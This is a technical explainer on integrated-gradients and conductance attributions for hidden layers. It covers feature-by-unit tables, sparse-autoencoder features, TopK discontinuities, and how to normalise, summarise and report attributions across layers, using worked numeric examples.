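| Sum | 2 | 5 | 7 |

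The rows add up to the hidden-layer attributions, 9 and −2, by the definition of conductance, and the columns add up to the input attributions, 2 and 5. Lundstrom and colleagues derive the column sums by moving the sum over hidden units inside the integral, where the chain rule makes it equal to the gradient of the target with respect to the feature. That step requires a complete layer. In the earlier skip-connection example, where the layer is incomplete, the column for $x$ has only one entry, 2 through $m$, but the input attribution of $x$ is 6.

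Feature $x_1$ has the two largest entries in the table, but they mostly cancel, and its input attribution is smaller than that of $x_2$. Feature $x_2$ gets +2 through $h_2$, even though $h_2$'s own attribution is negative, because raising $x_2$ lowers $h_2$, and lowering $h_2$ raises the target output. So some features can contribute positively through a unit whose own attribution is negative.

### Why straight-path layer IG has no such table

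Dhamdhere and colleagues see treating the hidden layer as the input as having a significant disadvantage, because it doesn't break attributions down by input feature. The straight path ignores the layers below, so the input line has no natural point for evaluating the unit's response to a feature.

An analyst can instead work in two stages, first using IG to divide each hidden unit's change in activation among the input features, then multiplying each part by the unit's average gradient along the straight hidden path. In the small network, this gives the exact table. For instance, $h_1$ rises by 3, of which 2 comes from $x_1$ and 1 from $x_2$, and multiplying these parts by the gradient of 3 gives 6 and 3.

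In general, though, only the row sums are correct. In the earlier example with $y_1 = x_1^2$ and $y_2 = x_2$, each hidden unit depends on a single feature, so the features receive the units' straight-path attributions of 1/3 and 2/3, whereas IG at the input gives them 1/2 each.

### What the table costs

The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels with 49 positions each, or 100,352 units. The input has 150,528 colour values, so a table with an entry for each pair of hidden unit and colour value has about 15 billion entries. Melander and colleagues point out that the direct calculation needs a backward pass for every hidden unit at every step. With 50 steps, that's about 5 million passes for one image. Lundstrom and colleagues suggest that this takes so much computation because of the design of standard software, which efficiently finds the gradient of one output with respect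 to many inputs but not the gradients of many hidden units at once.

Most questions can be answered with one row or one group of rows. To find which pixels a channel used, the analyst computes the gradient of the target at the hidden layer, sets it to zero for every unit outside the channel, and continues the backward pass to the input. The analyst then averages the results along the line and multiplies by the change in each feature to get the channel's row. For $h_1$, zeroing the other unit changes the gradient at the hidden layer from (3, −2) to (3, 0), which becomes (3, 3) at the input. Multiplying by the feature changes of 2 and 1 gives 6 and 3. This takes one backward pass per step, the same as ordinary IG, however many units the group contains.

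### Finding the units behind a region of the input map

An analyst may also start from a region of the input map, such as a face, and ask which hidden units are responsible for its attribution. Summing the table's columns for the pixels in that region gives the contribution of each hidden unit $j$, $C_{Sj} = \sum_{i \in S} C_{ij}$, where $S$ is the set of features in the region.

Lundstrom and colleagues compute this sum without the individual entries by adapting the step algorithm for conductance. Let $d$ be the change from baseline to input for features in the region, with zeros elsewhere. In slightly simplified form, their estimate with $N$ steps is

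$$C_{Sj} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\partial g}{\partial h_j}\big(h(\gamma(\tfrac{k}{N}))\big)\Big[h_j\big(\gamma(\tfrac{k}{N}) + \tfrac{d}{N}\big) - h_j\big(\gamma(\tfrac{k}{N})\big)\Big].$$

At each point on the line, the network runs once as usual and once with only the region's features moved a little further. The bracket is the resulting change in the unit's activation. One extra forward pass per step gives this change for every unit in the layer.

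With $x_2$ as the region and 10 steps, raising $x_2$ by 0.1 at each point raises $h_1$ by 0.1 and lowers $h_2$ by 0.1. Multiplying these changes by the gradients, 3 and −2, gives 0.3 and 0.2. Over ten steps, these add up to 3 and 2, the $x_2$ column of the table. To check the number of steps, Lundstrom and colleagues add each unit's values for the region and its complement and compare the sum with the unit's ordinary conductance. Here the complement is $x_1$, and the sums are 3 + 6 = 9 and 2 − 4 = −2.

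They tried the search on a photograph of two traffic lights, where most of the input attribution lay in or near a box around the right-hand light. They ranked the units of one convolutional layer by their attribution for that box, set the top 1% to zero and recomputed the input map. The highlighted area moved to the left-hand light, and the classifier's confidence rose slightly, from 0.981 to 0.996. When they instead zeroed the top 1% of units ranked by ordinary conductance, the confidence fell to 0.939 and the map became scattered.

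The search found units tied to the right-hand light. But the units with the largest positive attributions for the box weren't necessary for the prediction, presumably because the other light provided enough evidence. The region's attribution describes how the network used the pixels along this path, which may not match the effect of removing the units.

### Adding up channels and words

A convolutional layer has a separate unit for each channel at each position, but an analyst usually wants one attribution per channel. Summing each channel's attributions over positions preserves the layer's total, while averaging them divides each channel's sum by the number of positions.

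Positive and negative values at different positions can cancel, so the result also depends on whether one separates them before or after adding over positions. Melander and colleagues say in their main text that they separate the signs first, but the formulas in their supplement add first.

In their vision transformer, Melander and colleagues summed over the image patches as if they were positions in a convolutional layer. They warn that this may not suit transformers, which don't have to apply the same pattern detectors everywhere in the image. One dimension of the residual stream could mean different things at different patches, and the sum would then combine unrelated signals.

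For text, the input features are the coordinates of each word's embedding, and a single coordinate rarely means anything to a reader. The sentiment model of Dhamdhere and colleagues represents each word by 50 numbers, so a word's attribution is the sum of 50 attributions. If the model splits a word into several tokens, the word's attribution is the sum over all of its tokens.

Summing a word's attributions over its embedding coordinates keeps the sign and preserves the total. The length of the attribution vector, which some analysts may prefer, does neither. If a word has three coordinates with attributions of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, the sum is 0.4 and the length is 0.55. The analyst can also sum over embedding coordinates within each row of the feature-by-unit table to get each word's attribution through each hidden unit.

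### Enlarging a hidden map to the size of the image

A channel's attributions form a small map, such as 7 by 7, and a common shortcut is to enlarge this map and lay it over the image. Suppose one position has an attribution of 8 and corresponds to a 4-by-4 block of pixels. Copying 8 into all 16 pixels inflates the total to 128, whereas dividing it evenly, with 0.5 per pixel, keeps the total at 8.

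Image-resizing functions are normally designed to preserve brightness rather than sums. When a 7 by 7 map is enlarged to 224 by 224, each value covers 1,024 pixels, so the total grows by a factor of about 1,024. Dividing the enlarged map by the ratio of its sum to the original sum corrects this, provided the original sum isn't close to zero. The correction doesn't affect the pattern in a single map, but it matters when adding several maps or comparing their values with those of input IG.

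Even with the right total, an enlarged map shows where the hidden unit is, which is only a rough guide to the pixels that affected it. Each unit in a convolutional layer takes input from a patch of the layer below, so the area of the image that can affect a unit widens with depth. For example, five layers of 3 by 3 filters that each halve the width and height turn a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 7 by 7 map. Each unit in that map can respond to an area 63 pixels wide, about twice the width of its 32-pixel block, so all of its evidence may come from outside the block. In a transformer, attention can bring in information from anywhere in the image. The unit's row in the feature-by-unit table avoids this problem because it is computed by following the gradient down to the pixels.

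### Heat maps that integrate over several layers

Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions*, propose IIA, a method that appears to combine input and hidden-layer attributions in one picture. The versions they tested interpolate only a few of a network's layers, though they describe the method as using information from all of them. Double integration moves both the input image and the last layer's activations from a reference to their actual values, in 10 steps each, giving 100 combinations. Triple integration also moves the second-to-last layer's activations, giving 1,000.

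For convolutional networks, the method maps only the last layer. At each combination of steps, it multiplies the layer's activations by their gradients. It then averages these products over the steps, multiplies the average by the change in activation from the reference, averages over channels and enlarges the result to the image's size. The reference is the smallest activation in each channel, so it generally differs from a baseline image's activations. For vision transformers, the method interpolates attention matrices instead, and combines the attention heads' matrices and gradients from the whole model into one map.

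Barkan and colleagues report that IIA outperformed other methods on tests of explanation and segmentation. Their maps may be good at locating objects, but the values aren't comparable with IG, because the formula contains the activation twice. Suppose $h_1$ is one position in a channel whose smallest activation is 0. If the input is at a fraction $a$ of its full value and the interpolated activation at a fraction $b$ of what that input produces, double integration gives

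$$\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 3a \times (3ab \times 3)\,db\,da = 4.5 .$$

The conductance is 9. If the unit's activation were 10 times larger and its outgoing weight 10 times smaller, the network would compute the same function. The conductance would still be 9, but double integration would give 45.

### Contribution modes

A map of one channel may mean little if the network relies on channels in combination. Melander and colleagues therefore look for groups of channels whose attributions tend to be large on the same images. They keep the positive parts of the channel attributions from their ImageNet run and train a sparse autoencoder on them. This is a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few patterns at a time.

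Each pattern, which they call a contribution mode, is a list of non-negative weights, one per channel. For each image, the autoencoder gives every mode a loading, sets loadings below a threshold to zero, and sums the modes, each multiplied by its loading, to reconstruct the attributions. If two modes over three channels are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3), the reconstruction for an image with loadings 1 and 2 is (2, 3, 6). Training reduces the squared difference between the reconstruction and the attributions. With three times as many modes as channels, the reconstructions accounted for 85% of the variance on average.

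The training used no class labels, yet the modes correlated more strongly with the image classes than single channels did. In the middle layers of ResNet-50, they also correlated more strongly than modes learned from activations. This suggests that the groups are meaningful. However, keeping only positive attributions leaves out channels that lower the target. In the small network, this would keep the 9 from $h_1$ and drop the −2 from $h_2$, so the modes would describe more than the total change of 7.

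To show a mode in an image, Melander and colleagues select its most heavily weighted channels and trace them to pixels. By linearity, the exact map is the sum of those channels' rows in the feature-by-unit table, and its values sum to the channels' combined attribution. They derive this exact map, but it requires integration, so for their pictures they evaluate all the gradients once, at the actual image, and multiply by the pixel values. In these pictures, two modes associated with the class "violin" highlighted features such as shiny wood and hands, including in images of other classes.

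This approximation is exact for a linear network but can be wrong when gradients change along the path. For the earlier target $T$, with input (2, 1) and baseline (0, 1), $x_1$ has exact attributions of 4 through $h_1$ and −2 through $h_2$. The approximation gives 6 and −4, which happen to add up to the correct total of 2, so checking the total wouldn't reveal the error.

Melander and colleagues also learned the ResNet-50 modes from attributions to a logit, but made the pictures from gradients of the probability and kept only the positive pixel contributions. The pictures are useful for judging what a mode responds to, but their values therefore don't divide the mode's attribution among the pixels. When an analyst needs that division for a few images, computing the exact net map is practical because blocking the gradient outside the mode's channels takes one backward pass per step.

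### Where a unit gets its evidence and what it represents

A row of the feature-by-unit table shows where a unit's evidence came from in one image. If the evidence comes from a bright spot on a car, the unit could be detecting glare, white paint or curved metal. Determining which requires comparing many images in which the evidence comes from different objects.

Dhamdhere and colleagues traced single filters in the Inception image classifier back to the input by drawing each filter's conductance at the pixel level. One filter in an early layer picked out glare on objects of many classes, and one in a later layer picked out red regions. Another had high conductance for both cheeseburgers and bagels and seemed to respond to their bread-like surface. These descriptions are hypotheses based on example images, and a filter that responds to glare in those images could also respond to something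 else.

For the sentiment classifier, they began with the sentence "this is not good" and found three filters with high attribution to "not good". They then ran about 4,000 film-review sentences through the network and listed those on which any of the three filters had high conductance. The list contained negations and phrases that weaken a statement, along with some stray errors. When they started from "not bad" instead, they found a different set of filters that were more specific to negation.

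A list like this can reveal false alarms but not misses, because it leaves out negated sentences on which the filters had low conductance. It therefore can't show how much of the network's handling of negation depends on those filters. It can also miss inputs that activate a filter without affecting the target. For example, a glare filter may respond strongly to a shiny spoon in a photograph of a dog and still have almost no conductance for "dog". When naming a unit, it makes sense to look at inputs with high activation, which show what the unit detects, as well as inputs with high conductance, which show when the network uses it.

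Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest that names could eventually make it possible to explain predictions in plain language, for example by saying that half of a prediction came from shape and about 20% from glare. Such percentages can mislead when positive and negative attributions partly cancel. In the small network, $h_1$ would account for 129% of the change and $h_2$ for −29%.

### Integrated gradients on sparse-autoencoder features

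In language models, researchers often replace the hidden units with units that are easier to name. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations, whereas Melander and colleagues train theirs on attributions. The autoencoder writes the activation vector as

$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \varepsilon ,$$

where $v_i$ are learned directions called features, $f_i$ are their coefficients (most of them zero on any given input), $b$ is a constant vector and $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error. These features are hidden quantities, unlike the input features discussed so far.

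Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, applied IG to such features in Pythia-70M, a small language model. They replaced the activation with the right-hand side of this equation, which made the coefficients and the error part of the network. The model's output stays the same, but the software can compute a gradient for each coefficient. This equals the gradient with respect to the activation vector, projected onto the direction $v_i$.

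If the software recomputes the error term $\varepsilon$ as the activation minus the reconstruction, changing a feature's coefficient changes the reconstruction and the error by equal and opposite amounts, so every feature gets a gradient of zero. Marks and colleagues avoid this by treating the error as a constant when they compute the features' gradients.

In one experiment they compared sentences that differ in grammatical number, as Arora and colleagues did, and used the difference between the log probabilities of the two verb forms as the target. They moved the coefficients in 10 steps along a straight line between their values for the two sentences. This is straight-path IG, so it has no table linking features to words. Their sign convention is the reverse of the usual one because they measure the effect of replacing the original sentence's coefficients with the other sentence's. The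 printed formula also adds the 10 gradients without dividing by 10, which matters when comparing magnitudes.

Marks and colleagues also tried attribution patching, which takes less compute because it uses a single gradient. It was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. IG was much more accurate there, so they used it for their experiments.

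The results contain one number for each feature at each token position. When the sentences follow a template, so that the subject is always the second word, Marks and colleagues keep the positions separate. For other text, they add up each feature's numbers across positions, which gives one number per feature but no longer shows where in the sentence it mattered. To name a feature, they look at the texts that activate it most and the tokens whose probabilities change most when they switch it off.

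*Sparse Feature Circuits* reports that fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance on subject–verb agreement, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Part of that gap may arise because Marks and colleagues count any coordinate of a layer's vector as a neuron, including those of MLP outputs. In their own tests, Arora and colleagues needed far more units when they used MLP outputs than when they used the activations inside the MLPs.

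### Tracing autoencoder features to words

To find which words a feature responded to, an analyst can compute conductance along the line from the baseline embeddings to the actual ones, treating the feature's coefficient as the hidden unit. A table of the results needs a row for each feature and one for the error, because otherwise its columns don't add up to the input attributions.

*A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) instead scores the autoencoder features first, then uses the chain rule to carry those scores back through the encoder to the input embeddings. As the earlier example with $y_1 = x_1^2$ shows, dividing the scores separately at each stage can give word scores that disagree with input IG, even if each stage preserves its total. Analysts who use a two-stage method should therefore compare its word scores with ordinary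 IG for the same target and baseline.

### The part left to reconstruction error

In the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained, the error accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) measured 6% to 22% for publicly available autoencoders on small Pythia models.

The error's share of the attribution can be much larger than its share of the variance when the target is very sensitive to the direction of the error. Suppose an autoencoder reconstructs the small network's hidden activations of (3, 1) as (2.5, 1.5), and reproduces the baseline of (0, 0) exactly. The error is (0.5, −0.5), which has only 5% of the squared length of the activation vector. Multiplying the error by the output weights of 3 and −2 gives an attribution of 2.5, or 36% of the change in the target. The features account for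 the remaining 4.5.

Marks and colleagues therefore report the error separately. Removing the residual-stream errors badly hurt the model's performance, while removing the MLP and attention-layer errors did less damage. They also noticed that better autoencoders tended to leave a smaller share of the effect to the error. A list of features that omits this share may look complete while leaving out a large part of the target's change.

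### Features that switch on and off

TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of features at each position and set the rest to zero. This causes problems for gradients, because a feature's coefficient jumps when the feature enters or leaves the selected set. Li studied how this affects attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues used in 2025 to predict from gradients how a feature in one layer affects features in the next.

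In five public pairs of TopK autoencoders, setting one feature to zero changed which features the next layer selected in 74% to 89% of cases. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left accounted for most of the squared change in the coefficients. An ordinary attribution graph leaves out these changes because it is computed with the selection held fixed.

Li's alternative predicts the change in every feature's score, selected or not, and then applies the selection rule again. On one pair, this reduced the median error of the predicted coefficient changes from 0.74 to 0.12, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the error from predicting no change. Applying the rule again also improved a version that used IG to average the gradients along the intervention. But the more accurate coefficients gave a less accurate prediction of the model's output on subject–verb agreement.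 According to Li, this happens because the features entering and leaving the selection add up to a larger change in the activation than the model makes.

The jumps also affect conductance. Suppose a feature's coefficient is 0 until halfway along the path, jumps to 0.5 and then rises steadily to 0.8, while the target rises by 2 for each unit of the coefficient. The step algorithm uses the whole change and gives the feature 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The feature-by-unit table uses slopes, which miss the jump, so it gives only 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The activation vector doesn't jump, so other features or the error term offset the jump, and the layer's total is the same with either method. Since the total can't reveal the discrepancy, an analyst working with TopK features should compare each feature's row sum with its conductance from the step algorithm.

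## Normalising attributions from different layers

Normalising attributions means rescaling them before a comparison. In the small network with baseline (0, 0), the largest hidden-layer attribution is 9 and the largest input attribution is 5, a ratio of 1.8. Dividing each layer's attributions by that layer's absolute total reduces the ratio to 1.15, and dividing them by the layer's largest value makes it exactly 1. Both methods are common, but they measure different things.

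| Scaling | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 | 9 | −2 | How many logits did the unit add? |
| Divide by net total | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.29 | −0.29 | What fraction of the change did it account for? |
| Divide by absolute total | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.82 | −0.18 | What share of its layer's activity did it have? |
| Divide by Euclidean length | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.98 | −0.22 | What is the layer's pattern, whatever its size? |
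| Divide by largest value | 0.40 | 1 | 1 | −0.22 | How does it compare with its layer's top unit? |
| Rank by size | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Which units come first in their layer? |
| Multiply by number of units | 4 | 10 | 18 | −4 | How does it compare with an even split? |

### Output units and the net total

Unscaled attributions have the same units as the target and sum to the target's change between the baseline and the input. They are suitable for comparing layers on one prediction, but not for comparing attributions of a logit with those of a probability, or attributions for an image whose logit rose by 10 with those for an image whose logit rose by 1.

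Dividing a layer's attributions by their net total removes the units and preserves the ratios between them. If both layers are complete, their net totals are equal, so ratios across layers are preserved too, and $h_1$ still has 1.8 times the value of $x_2$. The safest denominator is the measured change in the target, $F(x) - F(x')$, because dividing each layer by its own sum can hide a route that the layer misses. In the earlier skip-connection example, unit $m$ accounts for 2 of the target's rise of 6, a share of 1/3, but dividing by $m$'s own total would give it a share of 1.

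The denominator also has to be the change in the target, not its final value. TruLens' documentation says that IG attributions sum to the output, which is true only if the output at the baseline is 0. With the baseline (0, 1), the small network's target rises from 3 to 7 and the attributions sum to 4. Dividing them by 7 would make 43% of the change appear unexplained.

This scaling is unreliable when the target barely changes. With the baseline (0, 0) again and the input (5, −0.9), the target rises by 0.5, and the input attributions are 5 and −4.5, or 10 and −9 after scaling. If $x_2$ moves to −1.1, the target falls by 0.5. Feature $x_1$ still has an attribution of 5, but its scaled value changes from 10 to −10. At $x_2 = -1$ the target doesn't change, so the scaled values are undefined. An analyst can set a minimum for the size of the change relative to the absolute total, leave out the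 examples below it and report how many there were.

### The absolute total

Dividing each attribution by the sum of the layer's absolute attributions works even when the net total is zero. It preserves signs and the ratios within a layer, and keeps every value between −1 and 1. But it loses the amount of cancellation. A layer with attributions of 21 and −20 gets the same shares, 0.51 and −0.49, as a layer with 2.1 and −2.0.

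A unit's share can also change when nothing about the unit has changed. If two copies with attributions of 15 and −6 replace $h_1$, as in the earlier example, $h_2$'s share shrinks from −0.18 to −0.09, although its attribution is still −2.

### The Euclidean length and the largest value

Captum's *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)*, a tutorial on a language model that finds answers in a passage, computes conductance at each of the model's 12 layers and adds up each token's values over the hidden dimensions. It then divides each layer's list of token totals by the list's Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squares) and draws all the lists in one heat map. The tutorial describes the attribution of the question word "what" as rising up to layer nine and then slowly diminishing.

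The scaling alone could produce a decline like that. If three tokens have attributions of 3, 1 and 1 at one layer and 3, 6 and −4 at the next, the first token's scaled value falls from 0.90 to 0.38 while its attribution stays at 3. Each layer in the tutorial includes every token position, so the unscaled totals should agree and the layers did not need to be scaled separately.

The same function causes trouble elsewhere in the tutorial. The "attribution scores" of 1.43 and 2.00 printed beside its first two examples are sums of scaled values, not changes in a logit. In the small network, such sums would be 1.30 at the input and 0.76 at the hidden layer, although both layers explain a change of 7. The tutorial also scales the word and position embeddings separately before listing their top tokens. The token "kinds" gets 0.49 in one list and 0.85 in the other, which doesn't show that its position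 mattered more than its meaning. (The list for a third embedding, the token type, prints the word embedding's values by mistake.)

Dividing by the largest absolute value is more fragile, because a single unit sets the scale. When ten equal copies replace $h_1$, $h_2$ has the largest attribution in absolute value, and its scaled value goes from −0.22 to −1. The largest scaled absolute value is also 1 in every layer, including an attention layer whose largest attribution is 0.02 logits. Dividing by a high percentile reduces the dependence on one unit, but it still makes weak layers look as strong as the others.

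### Ranks and unit counts

Ranks preserve only the order of the units. They are useful for decisions such as which units to switch off first, and they work for layers with very different distributions. They don't show how large an attribution is, since every layer has a first-ranked unit, and among thousands of near-zero attributions the order is mostly numerical noise. The analyst has to decide whether −2 ranks below 0.01 (by signed value) or above it (by size). Percentiles are better than ranks for comparing layers of different widths, because the 100th unit is in the top 5% of 2,048 channels but the top 0.07% of 150,528 colour values.

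Multiplying by the number of units corrects for width by making each layer's average attribution equal to its net total. The colour values and ResNet-50 channels in the earlier example would both average 10, the full rise in the logit. But the scaled values no longer add up to the change in the target, and they change when a layer gains units that have no effect on the target. For example, enlarging an image from 224×224 to 256×256 pixels with a black border that the network ignores raises every scaled pixel attribution by 31%.

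### Comparing spread instead of size

Many questions about layers concern how widely the credit is spread, and these need a summary of each layer, not rescaled units. The ratio of the absolute total to the net total, 1 at the input and 1.57 at the hidden layer, measures cancellation. For concentration, one simple measure is the effective number of units. If $a_j$ is the attribution of unit $j$,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j |a_j|\big)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2} .$$

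If $k$ units have attributions of equal size and the rest have none, this measure equals $k$. For the small network, it is 49/29 = 1.69 at the input and 121/85 = 1.42 at the hidden layer, so the attributions are more concentrated at the hidden layer.

The Hoyer index, which Melander and colleagues used to compare layers, comes from a 2004 paper by Hoyer, *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*. For a layer of $n$ units,

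$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \sum_j |a_j| \Big/ \sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}}{\sqrt{n} - 1} = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \sqrt{N_{\text{eff}}}}{\sqrt{n} - 1} .$$

The second form shows that the index contains the same information as the effective number, adjusted for layer width. The index is 0.28 at the input and 0.53 at the hidden layer.

Some versions of the formula leave out the absolute values inside the sum. *Quick and Consistent Sparsity Estimation for Streaming Images with Noise* (2023) uses the absolute value of the whole sum, which is equivalent under its assumption that all the values in its data have the same sign. Attributions usually have mixed signs, and for 9 and −2 that version gives 1.58, above the intended maximum of 1.

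Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested 15 concentration measures against six criteria, most of them taken from the study of wealth inequality. For example, taking from the rich and giving to the poor should lower the measure, and multiplying everyone's wealth by the same factor shouldn't change it. Only the Gini index, which is commonly used to measure income inequality, met all six. The Hoyer index fails the cloning criterion, which says that merging a population with an exact copy of itself shouldn't change the measure.

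Another of the criteria is that adding members with nothing should raise the measure. Both criteria matter for layers, which differ in redundancy and in how many units are inactive:

| Attributions | Effective number | Hoyer index | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 | 1.69 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 2, 5, 2, 5 | 3.38 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 2, 5, 0, 0 | 1.69 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 9, −2 | 1.42 | 0.53 | 0.32 |

The effective number doubles when every unit is duplicated, and adding units with zero attribution doesn't change it. The Hoyer and Gini indices rise sharply when such units are added, so a photograph with a large black background can look more concentrated than a hidden layer merely because its background pixels have no attribution. The effective number is appropriate for measuring how many units carry the prediction, while either index is appropriate for measuring what fraction of the layer carries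 it.

The Hoyer index's failure on cloning hardly matters in wide layers, because cloning a layer of 2,048 channels lowers the index by less than 1%. The Gini index is limited in narrow layers, because with $n$ units it can't exceed $1 - 1/n$, which is 0.5 for the small network.

A high Hoyer index also doesn't mean the small attributions are negligible. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) uses the index because rescaling doesn't affect it, but cautions that it arguably measures skewness rather than sparsity. Suppose one unit has an attribution of 100 and 99 others have 1 each. The index is 0.89 and the effective number is 3.9, yet the 99 small units make up about half of the absolute total.

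### Group the units first

Suppose a layer has two channels with two positions each. Channel A has attributions of 6 and −5, and channel B has 2 and 4. If the analyst sums over positions first, the channel totals are 1 and 6, and dividing by their absolute total of 7 gives A 14% and B 86%. If the analyst instead divides each value by the absolute total of 17 and then sums the absolute values within each channel, A gets 65% and B gets 35%. The effective number also depends on the grouping, and is 3.57 for the four units but 1.32 for the two channels.

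Dividing by the net total avoids this problem, because adding the scaled values gives the same result as scaling the sums. With any other scaling, the result depends on how the features are grouped. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a ten-item reporting checklist for attribution studies. Under the second item, researchers should state what counts as a feature, how they grouped the features, and whether they normalised, clipped or took absolute values of the attributions before displaying them.

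### Scale each example, or average first

Studies that compare layers usually average over many examples, and the order of scaling and averaging can change which channel ranks higher. Suppose channel A has attributions of 8 and 0.1 on two images, and channel B has 2 and 0.9. The target rises by 10 on the first image and by 1 on the second. The average attributions are 4.05 for A and 1.45 for B, so averaging first gives A 74% of the change. Scaling each image's attributions first gives A 80% and 10%, an average of 45%, which leaves B with the larger share at 55%.

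Averaging before scaling gives more weight to predictions with large changes, while scaling first counts every prediction equally. However, if scaling first means dividing by the net total, an example with almost no change can dominate the average. Adding a third image with attributions of 3 and −2.9, which sum to 0.1, gives scaled values of 30 and −29 and raises A's average share from 0.45 to 10.3.

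Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, studied which word positions each layer relies on in four language models. They slid a ten-word window over texts and computed the conductance of the next-token logit at every layer. They scaled the scores in each window to sum to 1 before averaging over words. In the early layers, the last two positions had about 30% to 40% of the total. This share rose with depth, and in the final layer the last word had almost all of the total.

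Scaling first suits this question, because otherwise a few windows with large logit changes would dominate. But the paper doesn't mention absolute values, and if the denominator was the signed sum, windows with little change could have had very large weights. That probably didn't happen much, because the profiles correlated above 0.99 between texts, including one with its words shuffled. The result for the final layer would hold under any scaling, because after the last attention layer only the last position can affect the next-token logit.

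*Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) follows a similar procedure with the MLP in each transformer block, but averages a word's conductance over windows within each layer and calls the layer with the highest average "dominant". This comparison needs unscaled values, because making each layer's values sum to 1 would remove most of the differences between layers. MLPs are incomplete layers, so the differences between their totals can be real. The totals also overlap, so the averages can rank layers but can't be treated as shares of the prediction.

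Plain averages also let positive and negative attributions cancel, so a unit with an attribution of 5 on one example and −5 on another averages zero. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a LessWrong forum post that defends IG for measuring how strongly features in different layers interact, uses the root mean square instead. This is the square root of the average squared attribution over examples. *SCALAR* (2025) does the same for connections between sparse-autoencoder features, using 576 sampled points, and reports that a second random sample gave virtually identical scores. This agreement shows that the sample was large enough, but doesn't show that the root mean square is the right summary.

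The root mean square drops signs and gives extra weight to large values. In the two-image example above, channels A and B get 5.66 and 1.55, which sum to 7.21, more than the target's average rise of 5.5. Apollo Research acknowledges that completeness fails but found no case where an obviously important feature scored zero when the layer's axes were well chosen.

Concentration measures also depend on whether they are computed before or after averaging over images. If one image has attributions of 7 and 0 and another has 0 and 7, the effective number is 1 for each image but 2 for their average. The per-image value describes a typical prediction, while the value for the average describes the whole set.

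### Dividing by a total over all layers

An analyst can give each layer a single score and scale the scores to sum to 1 across the network, instead of scaling within layers. *LAYA* (2025) does this with IG scores to compare them with the layer weights its method learns. This normalisation makes sense when several layers feed the output in parallel, as the branches of a network do.

In an ordinary chain of 12 complete layers with matching baselines, each layer's share, computed from net totals, would be exactly 1/12. Unequal shares come from something other than the layers' net effect, such as taking absolute values. They may also come from the baseline, since *LAYA* uses all-zero hidden states, which an actual baseline input may not produce.

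### Is completeness already the right normalisation?

One could argue that IG attributions need no further scaling. In the comments on Apollo Research's post, a reader doubted that anyone needed completeness or that any sensible method could achieve it, and saw no reason to care about gradients at the baseline. A respondent, apparently one of the post's authors, replied that completeness normalises attributions properly and that numbers without some bound hardly count as attributions, but said they weren't particularly confident.

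This argument has some merit for comparisons between layers. Completeness gives all complete layers the same total in the same units, and scaling each layer by a different denominator removes that common scale. Layerwise relevance propagation, an older family of methods, also aims to preserve the total. As *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) explains, its rules keep the total constant from layer to layer as they pass credit backwards through the network.

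But completeness doesn't limit the size of a single attribution, so a layer whose attributions total 7 can include a 9. It also makes the totals equal across layers only if the layers' baselines correspond. Apollo Research considers using each layer's average activation as its baseline and points out that these averages are generally inconsistent. If $x$ is −2 on one example and 2 on another, its average is 0. A ReLU maps 0 to 0, but the average of the ReLU's outputs on the two examples is 1. Each layer's attributions would then sum to a different change in the network's output.

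Completeness can also lead IG to give the same attributions for targets that depend on their features differently. Suppose two features both rise from 0 to 1. For the target $x_1 x_2$, resetting either feature to 0 removes the whole effect. For $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$, resetting one feature changes nothing, because the other is enough to keep the target at 1. IG gives each feature ½ in both cases. The effects of resetting distinguish the two targets, but they sum to 2 for the first and 0 for the second, while the target changes by 1 in both. Sarpong and Commey cite a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that generalises this kind of conflict, showing that no attribution method can combine linearity, completeness and a certain form of faithfulness to the model.

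Apollo Research also claims that IG is the only method that satisfies completeness, three other standard axioms and consistency under rotations of the layer's axes. The proof sketch starts from the cost-sharing theorem, but Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the theorem's use for neural networks was faulty, so the uniqueness claim isn't established. Completeness is a useful accounting rule for comparing layers, but it doesn't guarantee that each unit's share is correct.

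### What to report

No single scaled value is enough, but a short list of unscaled values and summaries lets readers compute most of the alternatives themselves. For the small network, it would look like this:

| Quantity | Input layer | Hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the target | 7 | 7 |
| Net total | 7 | 7 |
| Absolute total | 7 | 11 |
| Absolute total / size of net total | 1 | 1.57 |
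| Largest attribution | 5 | 9 |
| Number of units | 2 | 2 |
| Effective number of units | 1.69 | 1.42 |
| Hoyer index | 0.28 | 0.53 |

Reporting the change in the target beside the net total lets readers see any gap between them. The number of units should come with a description of how they were grouped, such as "channels, summed over positions with their signs". For a set of examples, it makes sense to compute each row separately for each example and report the median and interquartile range, since a few predictions with almost no change can distort an average ratio.

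## Drawing attributions from several layers on one scale

Analysts usually draw attributions as heat maps because summary tables can't show where in an image they lie. A common mistake when drawing several layers is to let the software set a separate colour scale for each. In the small network, the largest attribution is 5 at the input and 9 at the hidden layer. If each layer has its own scale, both appear at full strength. If the layers share limits of −9 and 9, only the 9 does, and the 5 appears at 5/9 (0.56) of full strength.

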